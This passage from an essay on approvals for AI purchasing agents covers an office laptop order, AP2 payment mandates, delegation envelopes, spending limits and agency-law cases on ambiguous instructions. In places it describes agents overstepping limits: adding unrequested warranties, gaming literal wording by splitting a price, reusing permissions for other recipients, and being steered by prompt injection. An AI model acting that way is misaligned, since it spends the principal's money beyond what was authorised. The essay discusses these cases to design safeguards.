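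**Which details must be fixed depends partly on whether the agent or its provider gains.** Section 201 stops most agents who are not close family from benefiting themselves, even when they hold an express power. An AI agent has no money of its own, but the company that runs it may earn a commission from some shops or own one of them. If so, the choice of shop needs more control than the price alone would suggest.

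Whether a detail must be fixed before approval depends partly on whether the approver can know its value now. The manager knows how many people are starting work and where they will sit, but nobody knows next week's laptop price. Leaving out a known value saves the manager a few seconds and risks the agent getting it wrong.

A company can apply these criteria in four steps:

1. List every value the final action needs, then add whatever comes with those choices, such as a supplier's terms on returns.
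2. Fix each value that the approver can know now if it decides who benefits, if the agent's provider could gain from it, if a bad choice could cause a serious loss that nobody can undo, or if no outside standard could supply it.
3. If such a value can't be known yet, limit it so that even the worst permitted choice would be tolerable. If no limit can do that, let the agent prepare the action but require a second approval before it goes ahead.
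4. Of the remaining details, limit those where a bad choice would cost more than a question to the approver, and leave the rest free.

The first step is easy to do badly because the agent may have written the proposal and left something out. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests starting from the tool the agent is about to use. For the request "give Sarah a bonus", a payroll tool might require an employee number, an amount and a reason, none of which the request contains. An agent that fills in the missing values has made the decision for the user. The paper also argues that policy should determine which actions count as high-impact for each tool, so that this doesn't have to be inferred from the wording of a request. A company can then sort the details of a laptop order once and reuse the result.

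The last step is to roughly compare the cost of asking about a detail with the expected loss from getting it wrong. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the manager's time, worth about $5. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the agent will order the wrong keyboard layout, and the mistake would ruin a $5,750 order, the expected loss is about $288. The layout is therefore worth a question, or better still a line in the approval, but the color of the laptop bags is not. The probabilities will be guesses, but the two figures will usually be far enough apart that this doesn't matter.

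### The objection that people will stop reading

One objection is that this procedure takes the work back from the agent. A manager who has to settle the supplier, the model and the return terms before approving may save little work by having the agent buy the laptops. Too many questions may also make approval less careful. A person who has seen twenty harmless prompts in a morning may approve the twenty-first without reading it, even if it is an important one.

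The objection is right about fixing every detail before approval, and vendors accept part of it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that reviewing every action the same way either slows routine work or lets a serious decision through. It recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, notifying the operator of medium-risk actions as they run, and holding only high-risk or irreversible actions for a person to approve. Software should also reject policy violations before they reach a reviewer.

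AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility, which covers only some of the criteria above. If an agent always bought office supplies from a shop that paid the agent's provider a commission, each purchase might still pass as low-risk and reversible. The tiers also apply to whole actions rather than to individual details. A laptop order might go into the approval tier because it costs $6,000, but the manager still needs to know which of its details deserve attention.

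Even careful reviewers may be unable to keep up. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that organizations built meetings, sign-offs and audits around the pace of human work, and that agents produce too much for these processes to absorb. Dykstra bases this argument on how organizations work and doesn't measure how reviewers behave. AWS doesn't give acceptance rates to support its warning either.

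An acceptance rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a week and 98 of them are fine. A manager who reads every request carefully approves 98 percent, which is almost the same as the 100 percent approved by a manager who reads none and lets both bad requests through. A company could test whether its managers were reading by inserting a few requests they ought to refuse, such as an order for 50 laptops, and counting how many they caught. AWS recommends logging each decision with the reviewer's name, reason and time, and the company could also use those logs to see whether people had started approving requests in two seconds.

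Some evidence suggests that the balance between safety and interruption can be adjusted. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian used software that stopped an agent when something it needed was missing. The software blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and scored 75 to 92 percent for usability on tasks the user had authorized. The lower usability scores mean a lot of interruption for people who did nothing wrong. The test also measured only the software's decisions, not whether a tired manager would still read a prompt after answering twenty others.

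Sorting can reduce the number of prompts because it moves the known details into one early approval. The manager answers a few questions while already thinking about the purchase, and hears from the agent again only if it can't stay within the limits. If the limits are so tight that the agent keeps returning, the number of prompts doesn't fall, so the company has to leave some choices to the agent and accept a few it would not have made itself.

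### Sorting the laptop order

For the five new hires, the procedure would give something like this:

| Detail | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of goods | Fixed: laptops | The manager knows what the new hires need. |
| Quantity | Fixed: five | No market standard could supply the number. |
| Delivery address | Fixed: the office | It is known, and it decides who ends up with the laptops. |
| Warranty | Fixed: none | The manager can decide now, and the seller or the agent's provider may profit from adding one. |
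| Passing the order to another agent | Fixed: not allowed | The manager chose to trust this agent and has not assessed any other. |
| Total price | Open, up to $6,000 | Prices may change, but the total determines the most the company can spend. |
| Supplier | Open within limits | The agent has to search first, but this choice decides who gets the money. |
| Right to return | Open, but there must be one | The terms vary by supplier, and without a right to return a mistake could cost the whole order. |
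| Model and unit price | Open within limits | Stock changes, but the laptops must be able to run the company's software. |
| Delivery date | Open, before the first day of work | The agent can't know the date until it finds a supplier, and a late laptop is little use. |
| Color and packaging | Free | Any ordinary choice will do. |

Another company might make different choices about some of these details. One that buys a warranty with every computer would require the warranty and raise the maximum price, and one with a trusted supplier would name that supplier. The manager would also have to decide whether "about $6,000" meant a maximum of $6,000, which is useful to settle before the agent starts shopping.

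With this approval, the agent could not have added the $900 of warranties or used a supplier that refused returns. If it had found the same laptop for $1,220 at a shop that accepted returns, the total would have been $6,100, and it would have had to ask the manager whether the right to return the laptops was worth going $100 over the maximum.

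## Setting limits on the details left open

In the sorted laptop order, the supplier, the model and the price were open "within limits", but some limits were vague. A limit is a rule, fixed at approval, that a completion must satisfy. It works best if someone other than the agent can check the finished order against it and reach a yes-or-no answer. "$6,300 or less, including tax" can be checked this way, unlike "a reasonable price".

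AP2, the specification for agent purchases, has detailed rules for writing and checking such limits. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was transferring AP2 to that industry association, which develops open standards. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now writing payment specifications based partly on AP2. The current version of AP2 is still 0.2.

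### From an open mandate to a closed one

A mandate in AP2 is a digitally signed document. Each purchase needs two of them. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both start as open mandates, which contain limits, and end as closed mandates, which contain final values. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the sequence for a user who will be away when the agent buys:

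1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts the two open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the user the limits and asks for confirmation, for instance with a fingerprint. Its software then signs both open mandates, and the user can leave.
3. The agent shops and fills a basket. The merchant signs a statement of the order, including the items and the price.
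4. The agent writes the closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, receives the open and closed payment mandates. If the closed one meets every limit in the open one, the wallet issues a payment token for the purchase.
6. The merchant receives the token and both checkout mandates, checks the order against the limits on items and merchants, and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor makes a further check that the payment belongs to this order.

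AP2 lets language models take part in the shopping. However, it requires ordinary program code to run the trusted surface and every check, because a language model could misdescribe the limits to the user or use faulty reasoning to accept an order that breaks them.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires each check to confirm that any value fixed in the open mandate reappears unchanged in the closed one, and that the closed mandate satisfies every limit. A checker must treat any limit it doesn't recognize as failed, so a merchant with old software can't ignore it. The merchant can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order in person.

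AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives the example of buying a pair of sneakers. The open mandate names one merchant, sets a maximum of $200 and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds into that hour, the agent signs a closed mandate for $199 to that merchant, which passes. A price of $201 would fail, and the agent couldn't raise the maximum to allow it, because any change to the open mandate would invalidate its signature.

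Unlike the stamp, the maximum isn't visible to everyone. The agent only has to reveal the limits that a checker needs, and the maximum is in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't normally receive. This protects the buyer, because a merchant that knew the maximum could raise its price to match. The protection is weaker if the merchant processes its own payments, because it then has to check the payment mandate too.

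### The agent's key, the expiry and the ban on overlapping attempts

An open mandate isn't tied to a specific order, so a thief who copied one could try to attach a different order to it. AP2 therefore requires every open mandate to name the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can sign a valid closed mandate, and anyone can check the signature against the public key. Allen v. Withrow applied a similar rule to deeds, but a completed deed didn't show who had written in the name.

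The key shows which software closed the mandate, but not whether that software was working properly at the time. A web page can contain hidden text that changes what an agent does, a technique called prompt injection. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this and treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests keeping the key behind ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. That code could refuse to sign a bad mandate from a manipulated agent.

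AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. An open mandate is a risk for as long as it lasts, since someone could steal the key or manipulate the agent, and the user's needs could change. An hour is plenty for sneakers that are in stock. A laptop order may need several days if the agent has to wait for quotes, but not a month. AP2 also recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates and notify them even about purchases that need no further approval.

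The agent also may not present an open mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. Suppose it sends the laptop order to one supplier, gets no reply for two minutes and tries another. If the first supplier was only slow, the company ends up with ten laptops. Both orders could satisfy every limit, and neither supplier would know about the other. The drawback of the rule is that if a supplier never answers, the agent has to wait or ask the manager for a new approval.

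This rule depends heavily on the agent's own software. AP2 allows wallets, card networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates, but doesn't require them to. A company that relies on the rule should check whether its wallet enforces it.

### Delegation envelopes

AP2 has limits for payments, but an approver may also care about how the agent reached its decision, such as whether it used current prices. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a more general way to describe what an agent may do. They define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that satisfy four conditions:

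D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here A is the set of actions available to the agent, and ∧ means "and". The four conditions are:

- **Semantic (σ).** The action is what the person asked for, such as an order for five laptops.
- **Evidentiary (ε).** The agent relied on acceptable information, such as a quote that is still valid.
- **Procedural (π).** The agent used a permitted method, such as the company's purchasing account.
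- **Institutional (ι).** The agent has permission to act, under an approval from someone who can commit the money.

An action must satisfy all four, so a very good price can't make up for the manager having no power to approve the order.

Armesto and Kolb's main example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. Its flight data must be less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, the agent can place a hold on a fare and draft a message. If a case is near a limit, such as a fare increase close to $200, it must ask. If a case is outside the limits, it must refer the decision to a person or do nothing.

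The paper's sample rule, however, has no margin for "close to". It permits an increase of $199 and refers one of $201. A company that wants to be asked about increases near the limit has to add a second figure, such as $180, above which the agent asks.

A program can check a fare exactly, but the agent may have to guess whether a hotel is suitable for a client. For such cases, Armesto and Kolb give a version of the envelope that uses probabilities:

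Dα = { a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)) }

R(a) measures how serious the action is, and α is the confidence the action requires, which stays the same or rises as seriousness increases. The probability is conditional on what the agent has seen so far and on the terms of its task.

Suppose a company requires an agent to be 80 percent confident that an order meets four conditions before drafting it, and 95 percent confident before placing it if it can't be returned. If the agent is 97 percent sure of each condition and the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent, which is enough only to draft the order. At 99 percent for each condition, the chance is about 96 percent, and the agent can place the order.

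It is hard to find someone to supply the probabilities. If the agent estimates its own, an overconfident agent gets a larger envelope than a careful one. Armesto and Kolb offer a framework without experiments, and they acknowledge that such estimates can be wrong or gamed. It seems safer to use probabilities only for conditions that a program can't check directly. A spending limit doesn't need them, because a program can check whether a $6,301 order exceeds a $6,300 limit regardless of the agent's confidence.

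Under this formula, if the manager tightens a condition and changes nothing else, the new envelope contains no action that the old one excluded, so adding a limit halfway through a purchase can't accidentally authorize anything new. This doesn't hold if the manager also gives the agent a new tool, because that expands the set of available actions.

### Grants that free one value at a time

An open mandate starts with a purchase that doesn't exist yet, whereas the system in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) starts with a complete action that the user can see. The user approves that action and can tick "allow similar" to permit others like it. Software outside the agent's control then builds a grant from the approved action. Every value in later actions must stay the same unless the grant frees it, and the grant can free only amounts, up to a maximum, and free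 text, up to a certain length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses never vary. The grant also limits the number of uses and the total amount, expires, and works only in one session with one tool.

Suppose the manager approves a payment of $1,150 to a supplier for one laptop and ticks the box. The grant might allow three more payments to the same account, of up to $1,150 each and $3,000 in total. The agent could pay $980 for the next laptop without asking, but it couldn't pay $10 to anyone else.

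Grants and open mandates differ most when the approver forgets something. A grant fixes every value that it doesn't expressly free, so forgetting to free one leads to another question for the manager. An AP2 payment mandate with no limit on the payee leaves the payee open, so forgetting that limit may send money to a stranger. Software for open mandates could copy the grant's safer default by refusing to let the user sign until every important field has a value, a limit or an explicit "any".

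The grant design can't handle the first laptop order, however, because there is no earlier supplier to copy. A list of named suppliers is a reasonable compromise, because the agent chooses the supplier but the manager has already accepted everyone on the list.

Kodathala and colleagues tested their design against an agent that tried to reuse a permission for a different recipient. They simulated the approvers, using assumed error rates. With an approver who usually noticed important changes, the attack worked 20 percent of the time when each action needed its own approval and never when grants were available. With a careless approver, grants raised the attack's success rate from 30 to 70 percent, because one careless approval also covered later uses. These percentages depend on the assumptions about the approvers, but careless approval probably increases the risk of open approvals in general,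 so the manager needs to read such requests carefully.

### The laptop approval with limits

The manager could replace "order laptops for the five new hires, about $6,000" with this:

> Buy exactly five laptops from the attached list of models, in one order from Supplier A, B or C. The order must contain nothing else. The total, including tax, delivery and any extras, must not exceed $6,300. The supplier must accept returns for at least 14 days. This approval expires at 5 p.m. on Friday.

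The $6,300 settles the meaning of "about" by allowing 5 percent above the original figure. The agent's original order, with its five $180 warranties, now fails:

| Limit | How AP2 0.2 could check it | The $6,650 order |
|---|---|---|
| Five listed laptops and nothing else | A limit on the items and their quantity | Fails: it has five warranties |
| Supplier A, B or C | Lists of allowed merchants and payees | Fails unless the seller is on the list |
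| Total of at most $6,300 | A maximum payment amount | Fails by $350 |
| Returns for at least 14 days | No ready-made limit | Fails: the seller takes no returns |
| One order | No permission for repeat payments | Passes |
| Expiry at 5 p.m. on Friday | An expiry time in the open mandates | Passes if the agent orders in time |

One failure is enough to stop the order, but the limits rule out different problems. Without the warranties, the order costs $5,750, which is within the limit on the total, but it still fails because the seller takes no returns. With three warranties instead of five, it costs $6,290, which is also within that limit, so the manager needs the limit on items to keep the warranties out.

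The user sets this limit under AP2's *Checkout Mandate* by listing acceptable product IDs and a quantity. The merchant's software checks that every requested item is in the basket and that every item in the basket matches a request. If the user requested five laptops, a basket of four fails, and so does a basket of five laptops and a mouse. However, the check relies on the merchant's own product IDs, so a warranty passes if a supplier sells it with a laptop as one product and that product is on the list.

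The manager also has to allow for tax when setting the maximum. AP2 applies the maximum to the whole payment, so a 10 percent sales tax would raise the $5,750 order to $6,325, and the order would fail and come back to the manager.

Developers can also get the units wrong. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, so $6,300 becomes 630000, but the short example next to this definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who copied that format and entered 6300 would set a limit of $63, and the first order would reveal the mistake. The example for a total budget also appears to use dollars. Entering 630000 there could create a budget of $630,000, and the mistake might go unnoticed until the agent had spent too much.

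Returns are the hardest of these limits to check. In AP2's sneaker example, the merchant's statement of the order includes the text "30-day returns", but AP2 has no limit to compare it with. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, a specification for using AP2 in online shopping, gives merchants a field for return and refund terms. A developer could define a new limit that passes if the period in that field is at least 14 days. But the field is optional, and some merchants provide only a link to their terms. A merchant that hasn't added support for the new limit must also treat it as failed. Until all three suppliers support it, the manager could list only suppliers whose standard terms allow returns and tell the agent to avoid clearance items. This is less reliable because only the agent checks the terms of the actual order.

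### Two orders of $3,200

Suppose the agent finds a laptop on the list for $640 and orders five from Supplier A for $3,200. A fault then causes it to place the same order with Supplier B. Each order is for exactly five laptops from a named supplier and costs far less than $6,300. If the software checks each order separately, both pass, and the company spends $6,400 on ten laptops.

A cumulative limit adds each new order to what the agent has already spent:

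amount already spent + new order ≤ $6,300

| Order | Amount | Check on the order alone | Running total | Check on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,200 | Passes | $3,200 | Passes |
| Second | $3,200 | Passes | $6,400 | Fails by $100 |

The limit on quantity also has to apply to the total across orders. If each order had cost $3,000, a limit on total spending would have allowed all ten laptops for $6,000. The "one order" limit would have stopped the second order at either price, but only if some part of the system had recorded the first.

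Armesto and Kolb prove that a sequence of permitted actions isn't always permitted. They add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover cumulative risk, the order of the steps, and whether different people must take different steps. For example, a company might let an employee draft and approve payments but forbid them to do both for the same purchase. Neither step breaks a rule by itself, so a program that checks one step at a time can't find the problem.

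AP2 has a budget limit for mandates that permit repeat payments, which caps the total paid under each mandate. The limit works only if someone keeps track of that total. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the software that accompanies AP2, two payments that were each below the budget but together above it both passed unless the developer stored and added up past payments. They describe this as a problem for developers to solve, not a break in the signed mandate. A manager who saw "budget: $6,300" on a screen couldn't tell whether the developer had solved it.

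The running total needs to be in one place that every payment must pass through. Suppliers A and B can't keep it, because neither sees the other's orders. The wallet can keep it if the manager limits the agent to one company card. It should also reserve the money as soon as it approves an order. Otherwise, two orders sent at the same moment could both be checked against a total of zero.

The manager may sometimes want to allow two orders, perhaps because no supplier has five laptops in stock. AP2 doesn't let the agent split one open checkout mandate across several purchases, partly because of the risk of duplicate orders. The manager could instead sign two approvals, one for three laptops costing up to $3,780 in total and one for two costing up to $2,520 in total. The maximums add up to $6,300, so the company can't spend more than that even if nobody keeps a running total. But money saved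 on the first order can't go towards the second.

A spending limit on one approval also won't catch an agent that spends small amounts under many different approvals. Kodathala and colleagues add a second limit across all of a user's actions, except those that only read information. By default, their system asks for a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if an existing grant would cover the next action. A company that buys laptops would need a higher dollar limit.

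### What limits cannot express

Limits work well for amounts, dates, quantities and names, but badly for quality and suitability. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks for two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and wants to be "close to the main stage". A wallet can check the price, but it can't check "close" unless someone lists the acceptable seating sections, and the user may not know the venue well enough to do that.

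The usual solution is to replace the quality with something measurable. The manager wants laptops that run the company's software and aren't annoying to use, and could ask for 16 GB of memory and a processor less than two years old. A laptop can meet both requirements and still have a dim screen, the wrong keyboard layout or a loud fan. Adding requirements rules out more bad laptops but also some good ones, until the agent finds nothing to buy and comes back to the manager. Checking the requirements also depends on the merchant's description, which can be false even when it is signed, because the signature only proves that the merchant made the offer.

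AP2 largely avoids this problem by asking for specific products. Its limit on items consists of product IDs, so a user can't ask for "any laptop with 16 GB of memory" without defining a new kind of limit. If a request doesn't name a specific product, the merchant can make the user come back and confirm. Suitability therefore mostly has to be judged before the user signs. For the laptops, the agent could research the market and propose six models, and the head of IT could strike out two. The agent would then choose among the remaining four once it knew the prices and stock. The list will go out of date, but it only has to last until the approval expires on Friday.

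AP2's security guidance makes the modest claim that limits bound the worst result even if the agent chooses badly. Under the rewritten approval, the worst result is roughly that the company spends $6,300 on the least suitable of the listed laptops, from a supplier it knows, and has 14 days to return them. The right to return them partly makes up for the missing limit on quality, because someone can try the laptops and judge what the approval couldn't specify. But the new hires may have no computers while they wait for replacements.

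The limits also don't rank the orders they permit. An order for $4,500 and one for $6,200 might both pass, and the manager might strongly prefer one of them. If two of the new hires travel every week, light laptops could be worth the extra money, but the supplier's software can't check whether a laptop is "good for people who travel." The manager should still include that preference in the approval, in a separate field for guidance. The agent would use it to choose among the permitted orders, and the manager would know that no one else would enforce it.

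## Reading an approval that is silent or unclear

Even a carefully written approval will leave out some details. The rewritten laptop approval doesn't mention keyboard layout or who signs for the delivery. The original nine words left out much more, and people could read "about" in several ways. An agent that stopped at every omission would never buy anything, but if it treated every omission as permission, it could add warranties, docking stations and a printer. Agency law has a rule between these extremes, and the middle reading of the laptop approval is based on it.

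### Necessary and incidental acts

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act.

In the casebook's example of a necessary act, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country can buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, because the trip is impossible without it. Incidental acts are the ones that normally come with a job. An auctioneer who agrees to sell Paul's hand-painted figurines can accept bids, even if Paul never mentioned bids, because accepting them is a normal part of running an auction.

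In another example, Paul asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, which gives Adam incidental authority to sign a purchase agreement. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from junior high and adds a clause requiring arbitration of any claims about the bullying Paul suffered there. Although the clause is in a kind of document Adam may sign, he can't accept it for Paul because it has nothing to do with buying books.

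This comparison helps with the laptop supplier that took no returns. Nobody can buy laptops without accepting the seller's terms, including its terms on returns, so the agent probably had authority to accept this supplier's, even if another supplier would have been a better choice. It would not have had authority to accept a term committing the company to buy all its printers from the same supplier.

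Section 2.02 also requires an agent that knows what the principal means by a word to use that meaning, even if most people would read the word differently. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the facts it has notice of and its duty to the principal. If the manager had told the agent last month that "about" a figure means "not a dollar more", the agent could not rely on the ordinary meaning of "about".

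The agent's view of the principal's objectives must be reasonable too. The manager wanted five people to have computers. Nothing in the approval supports a broader objective such as "keeping the company's equipment in good order", which an agent could use to justify warranties, insurance and a repair contract.

It is less clear what an AI agent has notice of. A human buyer remembers a few recent orders, while an agent may be able to search every invoice and email in the company but may not have read them. It seems fair to expect the agent to check the places a careful buyer would check, such as the purchasing policy and the last laptop order. Authority has to come from the principal, so a supplier's web page is not evidence of what the manager wants, even if its checkout preselects a warranty labeled "recommended for business".

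### Reading for what the principal wants

DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains why an agent has to read instructions this way. DeMott, the reporter for the Restatement (Third), describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some others who manage someone's affairs, such as trustees, are substitutes who act in that person's best interests. Because an agent's principal can still give new instructions at any time, the agent must interpret the existing ones faithfully, as the principal would want at the time the agent acts.

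An agent has to consider whether the manager would want the warranties, unlike a trustee, who might buy them because they seemed prudent. The manager may reasonably prefer to risk a repair bill, so the agent may have no authority to buy the warranties even if it is right that they are a good deal.

Faithful interpretation also rules out exploiting the literal wording. Suppose the manager says no laptop may cost more than $1,200. An agent could order a $1,150 laptop and a $180 memory upgrade as separate items, and neither would exceed the limit. But the manager was obviously trying to limit the cost of each computer, and this one costs $1,330.

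An agent may also have to do less than the approval's wording allows. Under the American Law Institute's section 3.09, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the agent learns that two of the five new hires have withdrawn, it should not order five laptops, even if nobody has changed the number.

Silence is especially weak evidence of consent when the agent stands to gain. DeMott notes that a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal must cover a specific act or type of act, and the agent must first disclose the important facts. So a manager who never mentioned warranties has not agreed to let the agent's provider earn a commission on them.

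### Instructions with two meanings

Sometimes the principal mentions a detail, but the words have two reasonable meanings. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Livingston wrote to merchants in Mauritius asking for 500 tons of sugar, and said that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. They could buy only about 400 tons within his price limit, and shipped that. Livingston refused the sugar because he had wanted a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. But his letter could also mean that they should buy what they could, up to about that amount. The merchants had honestly followed a reasonable reading, so he had to accept the sugar.

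*Secretarial practice* gives the same rule for powers of attorney, but adds that the agent must adopt one interpretation "consistently". An agent therefore can't read "about $6,000" as the price before tax when comparing suppliers and as the total with tax when deciding whether there is money left for accessories.

A court in Ceylon applied the rule to an even shorter message in *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921). Over the Easter holidays, Weiss, a London merchant, had received an offer of 150 tons of coconut oil. He cabled his agent in India, Gordon Bonas: "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." Weiss wanted the seller to renew the offer so he could look for a buyer. Bonas thought he was to accept the offer if the seller renewed it, and he accepted.

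The chief justice, Bertram, conceded that the cable, read strictly, did not tell Bonas to accept anything. But cables are short and readers have to fill in what is left out, and Bonas could reasonably have inferred a further instruction, so Weiss had to honor the purchase. Bertram could have reached that result without extending the rule, because Weiss had presented Bonas to the seller as his representative and later took delivery of some of the oil.

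Bonas had not understood the cable at first and had telegraphed the seller to ask what it meant, but the seller was not the right person to say how much authority the buyer's agent had. Bonas asked Weiss to confirm the purchase only after making it, and Weiss promptly refused.

In another case, decided in North Carolina in 1932 and available on case.law, a company telegraphed instructions to its agent, who then signed a compromise settling the company's claim. A witness for the company said the agent had no authority to do that, but the court would not let the company escape the agreement by reading its instructions differently from how the agent and the other side had. The company had also apparently failed to repudiate the agreement once it knew about it.

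In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Bouck, 1935), the agent handled the ambiguity much better. A Wyoming lender had approved a $3,000 loan on a property with unpaid taxes and unpaid paving and storm sewer charges. It sent its Colorado agent, Smith, a check for $551.60 and told him it should pay the "improvement taxes" in full, along with $114.90 in overdue taxes. Smith used the money to clear the overdue taxes and pay one installment each of the paving and sewer charges. When the borrower defaulted, the lender sued Smith for not paying off the rest.

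Smith could not follow the lender's instructions literally because the check was too small. Redeeming the property from its tax sale cost $421.72, and the loan application listed $436.70 in paving and sewer charges, so paying everything would have taken about $858. Before the loan was made, Smith had written to the lender that he would pay the taxes and the charges falling due that year, and the lender did not correct him. Bouck held that the instructions were ambiguous and Smith's reading was reasonable, so the lender had to bear any loss.

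Smith's letters are a good model for AI agents. An agent that writes "I understand the $6,000 to include tax" gives the manager a chance to object before it spends anything. But the lender had months to read Smith's letters, while a manager may have only seconds before the agent places the order.

### When the agent can see the ambiguity

An agent that follows one reasonable reading is harder to excuse if it noticed the other and could easily have asked. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a Court of Appeal case about a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller), the judge Robert Goff said that an agent can normally expect to act on instructions without further inquiry. But if the ambiguity is obvious from the document, the agent may well have to ask the principal to clarify it, "if time permits". He added that modern communications made this easier.

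Leggatt (2023), in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, treated Goff's remark as part of the older rule, which protects an agent who follows an honest and reasonable understanding of an instruction. Acting on that understanding without asking may not be reasonable. Leggatt also discussed a customer in the 1920s who telegraphed his bank to stop a check, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong check number. The bank paid the check. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have noticed the possible mistake and asked. The House of Lords accepted that the bank had a duty of care but found no breach, so even experienced judges can disagree about when a mistake is obvious enough to require a question.

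The duty to ask about unclear words does not require an agent to question every unwise decision. In Philipp, fraudsters tricked a customer into sending £700,000 abroad. She clearly told the bank to make the payments and confirmed them by telephone. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse them on the ground that she might be the victim of a fraud. A company that wants its purchasing agent to warn about bad decisions should ask for that separately, because the rules on ambiguity don't require it.

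The older American Restatement (Second) of Agency is stricter than Goff about ambiguity. Under comment c to section 44, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act on the instruction. Under Goff's approach, whether the agent may act depends on whether it had time to ask and whether it was reasonable to go ahead. The American wording suits cases where misreading the instruction in either direction would be expensive. If the manager's message could mean five laptops or fifty, the agent should stop until it knows which.

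### Asking a question in seconds

An agent in Mauritius in 1872 could not get an answer from England before the price of sugar changed. Bonas could have got an answer by cable in a day or so. An AI agent can ask the manager in seconds and do other work while it waits, so lack of time is a much weaker excuse for guessing, unless the manager is away or the offer is about to expire.

The agent may also have written the unclear words itself. In the older cases, the principal chose the wording, which was a good reason to make the principal bear the loss. Here the agent proposed to order laptops for "about $6,000" and the manager only approved the proposal. If the agent can write an ambiguous proposal, get it approved and then choose the reading it prefers, the old rule protects the agent too much.

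But asking still takes the manager's time and attention, so the earlier comparison between that burden and the expected loss from a wrong guess also applies to unclear words. Many small ambiguities won't be worth a question of their own.

Software can reduce this burden by putting related questions in one message and saving the answers. A manager who says "we don't buy warranties" should not have to repeat it next month. But the saved answer needs a date and a scope, because a rule about laptops may not suit a $20,000 printer. The agent can also avoid many questions by checking the company's records first.

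### Look, ask or disclose

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that combines looking and asking. It starts from presupposition theory, a branch of linguistics about what a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that she has only one. If the agent finds two, it can't tell from the request which one to cancel.

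Their definition of a "licensed" action, in words, is:

> An agent may take an action if and only if, for every assumption the action relies on, the agent has seen that the assumption is true, the user has resolved it when asked, or the agent has disclosed it while the user can still undo the action.

Each assumption has to meet the test, though they can meet it in different ways. An agent that has checked the customer's name and the flight date still can't cancel if it doesn't know which of two identical-looking reservations the user means.

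**An agent can settle an assumption by looking** only if the assumption is true in every situation that fits what the agent has seen. If a search lists all matching reservations and returns one, the agent knows there is only one. It can't know this if the search always returns just the first match, because the result would look the same if there were two. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will act without asking equally often in two situations if everything it can read is the same in both. More careful reasoning can't make up for the missing information, so the agent needs a better search or an answer from the user.

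Asking resolves an assumption only if the agent presents it as an open question. "Shall I cancel the reservation?" is not enough if the agent has found two reservations and doesn't mention the second. Before the agent acts, the user has to choose between them or explicitly tell it to go ahead despite the doubt.

Under disclosure, the most permissive option, an agent can cancel one reservation and then tell the user that there was another, provided the user can still reverse the cancellation. The agent can even act on an assumption it has seen to be false, which the Restatement (Second) ordinarily would not allow. This approach is reasonable for moving a calendar entry but less so for a laptop order, where the company may have to pay for return shipping and the new hires may have to wait. The notice also has to reach someone in time, since a message on Friday night is little help if the right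 to cancel ends on Saturday.

The definition doesn't determine whether the user asked for the action. An agent could confirm a warranty's price, length and coverage without finding any reason to think the manager wanted one. The agent therefore has to apply section 2.02 first, and then check the assumptions behind any action the section allows, by looking or asking.

### A reading procedure

An agent, or someone judging its decision later, can take an unclear approval in this order:

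1. Use any meaning the approver is known to give the words, and check that nothing has happened that would make the approver withdraw the approval.
2. Decide whether the action is something the approval mentions or implies, or is necessary or incidental to it. If not, leave it out or request a separate approval.
3. If the action is covered but a detail is unclear, look for the answer in the approver's earlier messages, the company's policy and similar past orders.
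4. If two reasonable readings remain, look for a choice that satisfies both.
5. If there is none, ask one question that gives the readings and the difference between them. For a trivial difference, choose the cheaper or more easily reversed option and tell the approver.
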